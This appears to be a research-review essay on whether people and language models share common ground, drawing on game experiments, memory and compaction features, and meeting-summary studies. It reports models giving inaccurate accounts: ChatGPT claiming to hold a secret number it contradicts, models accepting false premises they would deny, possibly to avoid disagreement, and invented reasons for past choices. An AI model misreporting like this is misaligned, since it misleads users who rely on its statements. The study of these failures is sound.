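How far a person should reason in a guessing game depends on the opponent, so a person playing against a language model needs some idea of how it plays. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had people play the two-thirds game against ChatGPT and Claude. The participants knew which models they were playing, played for money, and learned the models' choices only at the end of the experiment.

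People in the study expected the models to be rational, but the models' guesses didn't show that level of reasoning. ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both guessed 50, which is the average guess of a player who picks at random. Newer models may well play differently.

The mistake was harmless in this game. If the prize goes to the number closest to two thirds of the average of all three guesses, any guess below 50 beats two opponents who both guess 50. Someone who expected perfect rationality and guessed 0 would still win, because the target would be about 22. But in the data-format example, a user loses 4 if they move because they wrongly expect the assistant to work out that it should move too.

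Studies also disagree about how deeply models reason in such games. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) reports that earlier studies of guessing games had found models reasoning at least as deeply as people, but its own tests found them reasoning less deeply in the 11–20 game. In that game, two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. Asking for 20 takes no strategic thought, 19 takes one step, 18 takes two, and so on. The models consistently took fewer steps than the 108 people in the original experiment.

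The same paper includes variants of the game that change how people play. In one, people choose 19 more often and reason less deeply overall, but the two most advanced models tested, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, gave the same spread of answers as before. A model that doesn't respond to what changes people's behavior is unlikely to predict that behavior well, whatever its average depth of reasoning.

None of these results directly measures whether models overestimate people. A model that guesses 0 against human players might be treating them as perfectly rational, or it might be repeating the textbook answer. Either way, 0 is a poor guess if the players average 33, because the winning number is then about 22. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by asking the model to predict people's guesses, or by describing different opponents to it and checking whether its own guess changes.

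Zheng and colleagues tested whether language models adjust to an opponent in repeated games of rock-paper-scissors. They used two simple programs as opponents and compared six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, with people from an earlier experiment. One program repeated its choice after a win and, after a loss, switched to whatever would beat its own last choice. Against this program, the models finished an average of 4.5 wins ahead and people finished 2 ahead.

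The other program repeated its choice after a loss and, after a win, switched to whatever its last choice would have beaten. People finished 6.4 wins ahead of it, and the models finished 6.4 behind. Choosing at random would have broken even on average, so the models were apparently following a pattern that this program's rule happened to beat. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, did worst, finishing 20 wins behind. The models could see the recent moves in every round, which gave them enough evidence to work out the program's rule.

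## Experiments in which people and language models share a record

The language models that played rock-paper-scissors could read the recent moves but often failed to work out what they revealed. Sharing a record with someone also involves expecting them to have read it. Experiments can therefore test whether the parties have the same information or whether each knows that the other has it, but few experiments separate these two questions.

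### Two models with the same stories

Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, came closest to separating them. They had language models play a game based on *Dixit*, a board game with illustrated cards. One player, the storyteller, picks a card and gives a clue. The others each add a card that fits the clue, then vote on which card was the storyteller's. The storyteller gets 3 points if some but not all of them guess correctly, and nothing otherwise, so a good clue is one that only some players understand. Most models gave clues that were too literal. In four-player games, 59% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's clues and 75% of GPT-5's were understood by everyone.

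A private reference solves this problem. In one experiment, two copies of the same model each received a prompt containing ten little-known short stories and the name of the other player who knew them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, hinted at a picture of a turkey by referring to a story about a Thanksgiving dinner. The strongest models gave 30% to 50% fewer clues that everyone understood than they did without the stories. But the stories and the knowledge that they were shared were added together, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

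In another experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 played together and always had the same stories. Ahuja and colleagues varied only whether the prompts mentioned this. Both models had a memory of the last three rounds. The researchers also checked whether each model's written reasoning indicated that the stories were shared.

| | Clues that used a story | Awareness of sharing | Points as storyteller |
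| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro, told** | 96% | 96% | 5.4 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro, not told** | 83% | 5% | 6.0 |
| **GPT-5, told** | 93% | 91% | 4.8 |
| **GPT-5, not told** | 20% | 10% | 1.2 |

When the prompt didn't say that another player knew the stories, GPT-5 rarely used them and its score fell by three quarters. Gemini did just as well without that statement. It seems to have used the stories simply because they were in its prompt, and its clues worked because GPT-5 happened to have the same stories.

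Neither model often worked out that the stories were shared, although both had evidence. A player who understands a reference that the others miss has probably read the story. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the models had a *reason*, in Lewis's sense, to believe the stories were shared, but didn't form the belief.

This result is weaker because the two prompts differed in more than one way. The prompt that named the partner also included advice to use the stories in clues. The other prompt lacked this advice and included a warning that the stories were niche and other players might not know them, which discourages the inference the experiment was meant to detect. GPT-5's lower score could be due to any of these differences. The awareness figures are also uncertain, since a model's written reasoning may leave out things that influenced the model, and GPT-5 provides only a summary of its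 reasoning. A cleaner test would change only the sentence about who has the stories.

Knowing that information is shared isn't always enough either. In a second game, a player gives a clue to a position on a scale, such as from "ephemeral" to "permanent", and tries to get a teammate to guess the position more accurately than the opponents do. The teammates were copies of the same model, had the same stories and knew it, but they succeeded only about a third of the time. They usually failed because the player giving the clue misjudged how its copy would interpret it.

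### A shared store that looks private

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which two agents had to multiply two numbers, but each could work out only one of them. In one run, the first agent had a number whose digits add up to 34, the second had one whose digits add up to 39, and both needed to answer with the product, 1,326. Two more agents worked on unrelated problems. All four could use a shared store for notes. Their instructions described it as a place to save intermediate results, without mentioning that it was shared or that other agents existed, and the entries didn't show who had written them.

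When the agents shared a store, both found the answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when another researcher independently rebuilt the experiment. They never both found it when each had a separate store that looked the same. The result also depended on an ordinary instruction to check the workspace again before submitting. Agents running on GPT-6 Astra read each other's entries in all 50 runs with this instruction, but in only one run without it, because they looked at the store once while it was still empty and didn't look again.

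A shared record can therefore help parties who don't know that they share it, at least when using it has no downside. Neither agent had to take a risk that would succeed only if the other acted. In the data-format example, the user does take such a risk and so needs a reason to expect the assistant to act. A log that the user mistakes for a private notebook doesn't provide that reason.

Mistaking a shared store for a private one can also cause errors. In one run, the two agents with unrelated problems saved their answers under the same name, and the second answer replaced the first. The first agent read back 77 instead of its own answer, 52. It recognized that 77 was wrong and submitted 52, but an agent that trusted its notes would have submitted 77.

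### People and a model solving puzzles

In the study of language, *common ground* is what people in a conversation take each other to accept for the purposes of that conversation. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people build common ground with GPT-4.1. In the task, one partner, the Helper, sees a pattern made of four pieces. The other, the Worker, can't see the pattern and has to recreate it from a set of 24 pieces, many of them similar. They communicate by text chat.

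Forty people each worked with GPT-4.1, 20 as Helper and 20 as Worker. In half the pairs, the Helper also received a picture of the Worker's board whenever the Worker reported a move. After a practice puzzle, each pair tried four more that used the same pieces in different arrangements, which gave them a chance to settle on names for the pieces. Poelitz and colleagues measured how often the final pattern was exactly right and how many words the pairs used. They also tracked how each partner referred to the pieces and had another model label each message as a proposal, a request for clarification, a repair of a misunderstanding or an acceptance.

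Pairs with the shared view solved significantly more puzzles. Neither group became more accurate with practice, and the shared view made no significant difference to the total number of words. Earlier studies had found that human pairs make up for the lack of a shared view by talking and checking more. The pairs with GPT-4.1 instead asked for fewer clarifications and made fewer repairs when the Helper couldn't see the board.

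The chat logs contain likely reasons for this. GPT-4.1 often didn't answer requests for clarification and lost track of corrections. When one participant asked whether a piece was in the right place, it replied that it couldn't see the board and gave the next instruction. People adapted more than the model. Some started using the pieces' ID numbers, which only GPT-4.1 could see at first, while the model kept repeating long descriptions such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern".

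The experiment doesn't separate the effect of seeing the same board from the effect of knowing that the other participant sees it, because participants knew which condition they were in. The improvement probably came mostly from seeing the board, since a Helper who can see a mistake can correct it even if the Worker doesn't know the Helper is looking. One could test this by showing the Helper the board without telling the Worker.

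*Common Ground Provides a Mental Shortcut in Agent-Agent Interaction* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2024) describes a simulation in which pairs of simple programs played a cooperative card game and adjusted to each other's style. Each program stopped adjusting once its partner's behavior and its own score seemed stable, which it treated as a sign of common ground. If both were right, they kept their high scores without continuing to model each other. Play became self-centered slowly if one was wrong, and quickly if both were. These programs are far simpler than people or language models, but they show how a false belief in common ground can persist, because a program that has stopped adjusting no longer learns from its partner.

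Poelitz and colleagues doubt that it makes sense for people and language models to aim for mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. A model can repeat a person's words or acknowledge an instruction because its training text contains such patterns, so these signs of understanding may not indicate common ground. Their benchmark therefore mainly measures whether the pair coordinate their actions successfully.

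This is a reasonable way to measure performance, but success doesn't show what either party knows about the other. The agents with the shared store succeeded nearly every time without being told that anyone else was there. The choice of goal matters most when success depends on each party's expectations of the other, as it does in the data-format example.

Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Corti and Gillespie found that people were less likely to repair misunderstandings when they believed their partner was an AI rather than a human. The benchmark can't confirm this because it had no human pairs for comparison. But GPT-4.1 didn't build on people's repairs, which suggests another reason they might stop making them. Better information about the AI might help if people make few repairs because of what they expect from it, but the AI itself has to improve if they have learned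 that repairs don't work.

### Past decisions and past dialogue

A session history contains what people did and what they said they would do. In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested which of these helps a language model predict a person's next choice. They used records of 42 students who had played six rounds of a version of the prisoner's dilemma with each of five AI agents. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 points and the cooperator got 0. The players could talk before each round, so a student could promise to cooperate and then defect.

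Eight open-weight models later predicted the students' choices from the past decisions, the dialogue or both. Zhang and colleagues randomly paired rounds in which the student cooperated with rounds in which the student defected, and measured how often the models gave the cooperative round a higher probability of cooperation. Guessing would score 50%. The models scored 80% with past decisions alone, 70% with dialogue alone and 79% with both, so adding the dialogue to the decisions brought no detectable improvement.

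In rounds where students had said what they would do, adding that round's dialogue to the earlier decisions from the same game raised prediction accuracy only from 73% to 74%. The overall change was small because the dialogue raised accuracy from 76% to 95% when students kept their word, but lowered it from 65% to 17% when they didn't. Nearly all of the statements were promises to cooperate, and students broke more than a quarter of those promises.

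The models made their clearest mistakes when a student announced a choice that they hadn't yet made in that game, and when a student had already broken their word. The table gives the average predictions for each situation and what students did.

| What the models saw | Student keeps a statement that departs from past choices | Student cooperates after breaking an earlier statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
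| Past decisions and this round's dialogue | 69% | 60% |
| The same, plus earlier dialogue | 60% | 49% |
| The same as the first row, plus a list of what the student said and then did | 40% | 40% |
| **What students did** | 40% | 29% |

The list helped most, although the models could have worked out almost all of it by comparing the earlier dialogue with the earlier decisions. They didn't do this, perhaps partly because they answered without first writing out any reasoning. The first column covers only 53 rounds from 20 students, so the exact match at 40% may be partly luck.

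In the data-format example, such an error could lead the assistant to move when it should stay. Suppose the user says they will move, and the assistant estimates a 69% chance that they will. This is just above the 2/3 it needs, so it moves. If the true chance is 40%, moving has an expected payoff of 6 × 0.4 − 4 = −1.6, and an assistant with an accurate list would stay. Real users would probably keep their word more often than this, because they have no reason to mislead the assistant in this example, whereas a player in the prisoner's dilemma can gain by breaking a promise.

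*Words or Deeds?* tests only the value of the information. The students weren't playing with the models that made the predictions, and they didn't know those models would read the record. A person who knew that an assistant kept a list of broken promises might make fewer promises or keep more of them.

### False and unstated premises

Two participants can read the same conversation and still be wrong about what they both accept. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, asked three models from 2024 loaded questions about the positions of German political parties. One question was whether voters resented the fact that the AfD, a far-right party, doesn't support permanent border controls within the EU. The AfD does support them, so a good answer would reject the premise. Llama 3 8B accepted it and replied that many voters were angry.

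| | Accepted the premise | Unclear answer | Rejected the premise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **GPT-4o** | 41% | 21% | 38% |
| **Llama 3 8B** | 31% | 48% | 21% |
| **Mistral 7B** | 64% | 26% | 10% |

Ignorance doesn't fully explain these results. Lachenmaier and colleagues also asked directly about each position six times. Even when GPT-4o answered correctly all six times, it consistently rejected the related false premise in only 53% of cases. Its accuracy on direct questions was 90% when the right answer was "yes" and 64% when it was "no". One possible reason is that it had learned the human habit of avoiding disagreement.

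When a model accepts a premise it would deny if asked directly, the user has reason to think both of them believe it. The exchange stays in the session history, where later messages can build on it. Under Lewis's definition, even a false premise can become common knowledge.

Small reasoning models from 2025 still had this problem. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) measured how accurately models judged claims as questions increasingly took those claims for granted. Reasoning helped considerably but didn't remove the problem. Qwen 3 8B's accuracy fell from 80% for neutral questions to 55% for the most loaded ones with reasoning turned on, and from 75% to 37% without it.

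*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found that methods for rejecting false premises consistently made models worse at answering questions whose premises were true. The models' fact-checking step often rejected premises just because it couldn't verify them. Since most real questions have true premises, overall accuracy fell. Instead of rejecting a premise it is unsure about, a model could answer and state what it is assuming, so that the user can correct it.

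Even a complete transcript can leave out premises that both parties need to understand it the same way. In *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid*, Chen, Zi and colleagues (2026) found that safety training can miss harm that a message implies but doesn't state.

### Whether models have any common ground

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that language models only appear to have common ground with their users. In his view, common ground consists of facts, such as the fact that a discussion is meant to be truthful, that persist unless something changes them. A language model has only patterns of words, learned from conversations between people who did have common ground, so it can switch from one apparent set of shared facts to another mid-sentence. Users overlook this because people instinctively attribute beliefs to anything that can hold a conversation.

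Worden also argues that a model has no beliefs because nothing happens inside it except digital electronics. That can't be why it lacks common ground, because he describes a conventional program of his own that represents common ground and also runs on digital electronics. His argument about stability is much better, and several of the experiments support it. GPT-4o answered direct questions correctly, then accepted the opposite in reply to loaded ones. GPT-4.1 lost track of corrections. Gemini used shared stories in most of its clues but showed almost no sign of realizing that they were shared.

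But people also let false premises pass to avoid an argument, and they forget corrections, so these failures don't prove that common ground is completely absent. Two results also count against the claim. GPT-5 used the stories far more often when its prompt specified who else knew them, and the models in *Words or Deeds?* made much better predictions once they had a list of kept and broken statements. In both cases, a written fact about the other party changed the models' behavior sensibly, although GPT-5's prompt also included instructions for using that fact.

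Models and people also share some associations before a conversation starts. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models in games where players have to coordinate without communicating, like the students who each had to name the same US state. The models often did as well as people or better by choosing answers that stood out. They did badly when finding the obvious answer required common sense about numbers or familiarity with a particular culture. A person can therefore expect a model to share many of their associations but can't easily tell which ones. Success in these games also doesn't show that a model knows its associations are shared, because two players who each pick what stands out to them will often match anyway.

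The evidence suggests that models can often use a statement about what the other party knows or has done, but are unreliable at working this out for themselves and at keeping track of it. The claim that models have no common ground at all is therefore too strong. Most of this evidence comes from models that have since been replaced, so the size of the problem today is uncertain.

Worden proposes giving AI systems a separate common-ground component, built with conventional software so that its contents stay stable. A session history partly serves this purpose by keeping the text of a conversation outside the model, but the model still has to infer which statements the user accepts.

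## What session histories contain in deployed assistants

A session history works as a shared record only if the user and the model can read the same text. In deployed assistants, they share some text, but each also has access to things the other doesn't.

### What the model reads and what the user sees

A language model keeps nothing of a conversation between replies. OpenAI's *Conversation state* explains that each request is independent, so something has to supply the earlier conversation again with every new message. That history can include the model's tool calls, their results and its reasoning, as well as the messages. A developer can also write the history by hand. In OpenAI's example, the developer types the start of a knock-knock joke, including the assistant's line.

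Anthropic's *Explore the context window* (2026) simulates a session with Claude Code, a coding assistant, in which a user asks for two bug fixes. It gives the size of each item the model reads, measured in tokens (words or parts of words), and how much of it appears on the user's screen. The totals are:

| On the user's screen | Tokens | Share | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full text | 3,665 | 16% | The user's messages, Claude's explanations and edits |
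| One-line notice | 10,490 | 47% | Files Claude reads, test results, some project rules |
| Nothing | 8,070 | 36% | Anthropic's instructions, project instructions, Claude's notes from earlier sessions |

The counts are illustrative. A user who only follows the screen sees about a sixth of the text but could look up much of the rest. The user can open the project files, may have written the project instructions, and can run a command that shows how much of each kind of content the model is reading.

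Claude can also hand research to a *subagent*, a second copy that works separately. In the simulation, the subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token result. The subagent starts without the conversation history, so users can't assume that it knows what they have told Claude.

The next table summarizes what users can do with each part of the history, mainly in Claude Code and ChatGPT.

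| Part | Can the user see it? | Can the user change it? | Can the user tell when the model used it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's instructions | Usually not | No | No, though the model reads them every time |
| User's standing instructions | Yes, in a file or in settings | Yes | Sometimes |
| Messages | Yes | By sending a correction | Only by judging the reply |
| Tool results | Often only a notice | Not the model's copy | The user sees that the tool ran, but not what the model took from it |
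| Reasoning | Not in full | No | No |
| Memories from earlier sessions | In part | Mostly | Sometimes |

### Memories from earlier sessions

ChatGPT's first memory feature, from 2024, was a list of separate facts, usually saved at the user's request. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes the current system, in which a background process draws on many conversations to write a combined account of the user and revises it over time. After a trip, for example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". This keeps the record up to date, but the record can also change without either party sending a message.

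Users can read and correct a summary of these memories, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that the summary leaves some things out. The list of sources that may appear below a reply also "may not show every factor" behind it. ChatGPT looks for past context only when this is likely to help. A user therefore can't assume that ChatGPT ignored a fact missing from the list, or that it will use a fact in the summary.

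Removing a memory can take several steps. Telling ChatGPT not to mention something again doesn't delete it, and deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it. Gemini users can type in facts for it to remember, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Google says that to remove something Gemini has remembered about them, users have to delete the chats that contain it.

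In a forum thread called *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one ChatGPT user complained that the new system was disruptive because they had used the old list as "a lightweight configuration layer". This is one person's experience, but the complaint makes sense because a user who reads a fixed list can expect the assistant to have the same words, and has less reason to expect this with a summary that rewrites itself. OpenAI lets some users switch back to the list.

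Claude Code keeps its notes in a file, but loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first. A user who reads a note on line 250 may wrongly assume that the model started the session with it.

### When the history outgrows the context window

The *context window* is all the text a model can refer to when writing a reply, including the reply itself. When a conversation gets too long for it, the application has to remove some of the text.

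The simplest way to shorten a session history is to drop the oldest text first, which Anthropic's *Context windows* mentions as an option for chat applications. Another is to clear old tool results. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a version that marks each cleared result with a placeholder. The application still has the full history, as Anthropic noted in 2025, so the user may be looking at a result that Claude can no longer read. With the placeholder, Claude can at least detect that a result is missing and run the tool again.

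The third method is *compaction*, which replaces older text with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes an automatic version that works in four steps:

1. The server detects that the conversation has passed a length set by the developer.
2. Claude writes a summary of the conversation so far.
3. The server puts the summary in a marked block.
4. Claude continues from the summary, and the server drops everything before it from later requests.

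Developers can also choose when to compact and keep the latest messages word for word, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*. In the simulated Claude Code session, compaction reduces 14,375 tokens of conversation to a summary of about 1,725. The summary is meant to keep the user's requests, important code, errors and unfinished tasks, but it omits full tool outputs and intermediate reasoning.

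OpenAI offers a similar process, but encrypts the result and describes it as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". Neither the user nor the developer can read it to check what it kept. According to OpenAI's documentation from early 2026, quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, one version kept all the user's messages word for word and replaced the assistant's messages, tool results and reasoning with a single encrypted item. The model would then have the exact wording of the user's instructions, but not of its own promises.

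An instruction can be lost in a summary. Suppose a team has a rule for the folder that contains its billing code: "Write dates in the old format until the accountants have switched." The team has set Claude Code to load this rule only when it reads a file in that folder.

1. The user asks for a billing bug to be fixed. Claude reads a billing file, the rule loads, and the user sees a one-line notice.
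2. Claude writes the dates in the old format. The user now has good reason to think that both of them know the rule.
3. They move on to other work, and the session reaches its limit. Claude's summary mentions the bug fix but not the rule. The user sees only the message "Conversation compacted".
4. The user asks for a new billing report. Claude creates the file without reading an existing one, so the rule doesn't load again, and the report has dates in the new format.

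Anthropic warns that compaction removes rules of this kind until Claude next reads a matching file. After step 3, the user still expects Claude to follow the rule, but Claude has no text containing it and no sign that a rule is missing, so neither sees a need to bring it up. Coordination fails here because the user is too confident that Claude still has the rule, whereas in the e-mail game it fails because the players doubt each other too much.

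The team can prevent this by moving the rule to the project's main instruction file, which Claude Code reloads after every compaction. The rule then stays in context even if the summary omits it.

A user who returns after a week may also have forgotten an instruction that the summary kept, and may be puzzled when the assistant still follows it. Claude Code doesn't display the summary, so the user may not realize where the behavior comes from.

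Repeated summaries increase the risk of losing an instruction. If each summary keeps a given instruction with probability 0.95, the chance that it survives eight summaries is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. In the data-format example, that is just too low for a user to move if the assistant will move only when it still has the instruction.

### Errors in machine-written records

A summary can also contain things that nobody said. Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, studied this problem in AI meeting assistants. They gave three OpenAI models the transcripts of 20 meetings, including product design meetings and parliamentary sessions. Another model wrote questions that a participant might ask, learning from earlier results which kinds of question caused trouble. A grading model then scored each answer for faithfulness to the transcript and for completeness. This process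 found 1,049 faulty answers, which a model sorted into categories. The five largest were:

| Error | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Overconfident paraphrase: an ambiguous remark becomes a definite claim | 27.3% |
| A count or "complete" list that the transcript doesn't support | 16.9% |
| A remark credited to the wrong person | 16.0% |
| Overstated decision: a tentative discussion becomes an agreement | 13.4% |
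| An invented or overly specific task | 10.4% |

These are shares of the errors, not of all answers. The most capable model, GPT-5.2-chat, gave faulty answers to 5.2% of the questions, and the weakest, GPT-4.1 mini, to 15.3%. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use because the search was designed to find failures. In a test on five transcripts, the search produced faulty answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 2.9% when the program picked the kinds of question at random. The study tested answers to questions, not meeting minutes or compaction summaries, though a model writing a summary could make the same mistakes.

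Records that overstate decisions are especially harmful to common knowledge because they misreport what the group has accepted. Suppose four colleagues discuss changing a data format without deciding, and the assistant records that they agreed to do it. Each may remember that they didn't agree. But if nobody objects to the record, each may conclude that the others consider the matter settled, and go along with a change that none of them remembers approving. Correcting the shared record would help more than private doubts, since everyone could see the correction.

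### What an assistant can keep to itself

A model that rereads the conversation before every reply and keeps nothing else can't carry a private thought from one turn to the next. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) demonstrates this with a guessing game. One player secretly picks a number with five different digits. After each guess, that player says how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the number. If the number is 12345, a guess of 12354 has three digits in the right place and two that belong elsewhere.

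Suppose two numbers fit every answer so far but require different answers to the next guess. A model that has only the visible conversation receives the same text whichever number it supposedly picked, so its chance of giving each answer is the same in both cases, and it can't reliably be right in both. Baldelli and colleagues proved a general version of this result for tasks in which an agent must keep something hidden and answer consistently with it.

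Such a model can still avoid contradicting itself if, before each answer, it works out which numbers fit its past answers, picks one at random and scores the guess against it. In simulations, games against such a player took an average of 5.92 guesses, the same as games against a player with a real secret number. The guesser couldn't use the results to distinguish the two players, even though one had no fixed number until its answers had ruled out all the others.

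In practice, ChatGPT's voice mode didn't manage this. In November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games against it in Turkish, using a program that always guessed a number consistent with the answers so far. ChatGPT claimed each time to have picked a number, but contradicted itself between the fourth and seventh turns of every game. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the program guessed it, ChatGPT said only two digits were right. When asked for its number at the end, in four games it named one that contradicted most of its answers, and in the other it said it had forgotten.

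Five games on one account are a small sample, but even occasional errors would cause contradictions in many games. In simulations, a player that was consistent with the earlier answers on 95% of turns still contradicted itself in 12% of games.

Apart from fixed instructions, an assistant of this kind carries only the visible conversation from turn to turn. This partly matches assistance games in which the human can work out the robot's beliefs because the robot has no private information, but a real user can't see the developer's instructions or everything the model learned in training. The assistant also can't keep a commitment if it never wrote down the details.

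If the system keeps hidden reasoning between turns, however, the model could write the number there and refer back to it. Many systems discard reasoning after each reply, but OpenAI lets developers keep it, and newer Claude models keep it by default. It isn't publicly known whether ChatGPT's voice mode keeps it. Keeping reasoning makes the assistant more consistent, but the user can no longer tell from the visible conversation what information the assistant has. If the system discards the reasoning, the assistant may be unable to recall why it made a choice and may invent a reason when the user asks.

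Kocakir and Ugurdag propose storing the secret in ordinary software. A server picks the number, publishes a *hash* (a code computed from the number and some random text), and scores the guesses. At the end, it reveals the number and the random text, and the user checks that they produce the same code. Finding another number that would match is practically impossible. The number stays private during the game, but the hash publicly records from the start that the server has fixed it.

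### Clarification in chat logs

People usually keep a conversation on track by asking what the other person meant and confirming that they have understood. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) counted such behavior in logs from WildChat and Bing Chat, where people talk to AI systems, and from MultiWOZ, where people talk to each other. Language models were three times less likely than people to ask for clarification and sixteen times less likely to make follow-up requests. Early failures of this kind predicted later breakdowns in the conversation.

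This fits the laboratory puzzles in which GPT-4.1 often ignored people's requests for clarification. But a low count isn't always a problem, because asking what a user means takes the user's time, and a model that can guess correctly doesn't need to ask. The link to later breakdowns is better evidence of harm, although hard requests might cause both the early failures and the breakdowns.

A log also can't establish how much of an answer the user read. A 2,000-word answer looks the same in the log whether the user studied every line or copied the last paragraph. A reply that refers to a detail is good evidence that the user read that detail, but a user who replies "thanks" may have read almost nothing. The assistant faces the same problem as researchers because it has only the same messages to judge by. If it puts a warning in the middle of a long answer and later assumes the user understood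 it, it may be relying on something the user never saw.

Beliefs about the other party are even harder to observe. A user who repeats an instruction after a compaction may think the assistant has lost it, or may just want to stress it. If the user doesn't repeat it, they may be confident that the assistant still has it, or they may have forgotten it. Shared transcripts can also leave out part of what the model used. A shared link to a ChatGPT conversation, for instance, doesn't include the list of memories behind each reply. Researchers could learn more by stopping users partway through a session, asking which instructions they think the assistant still has, and comparing their answers with the text the model is reading.
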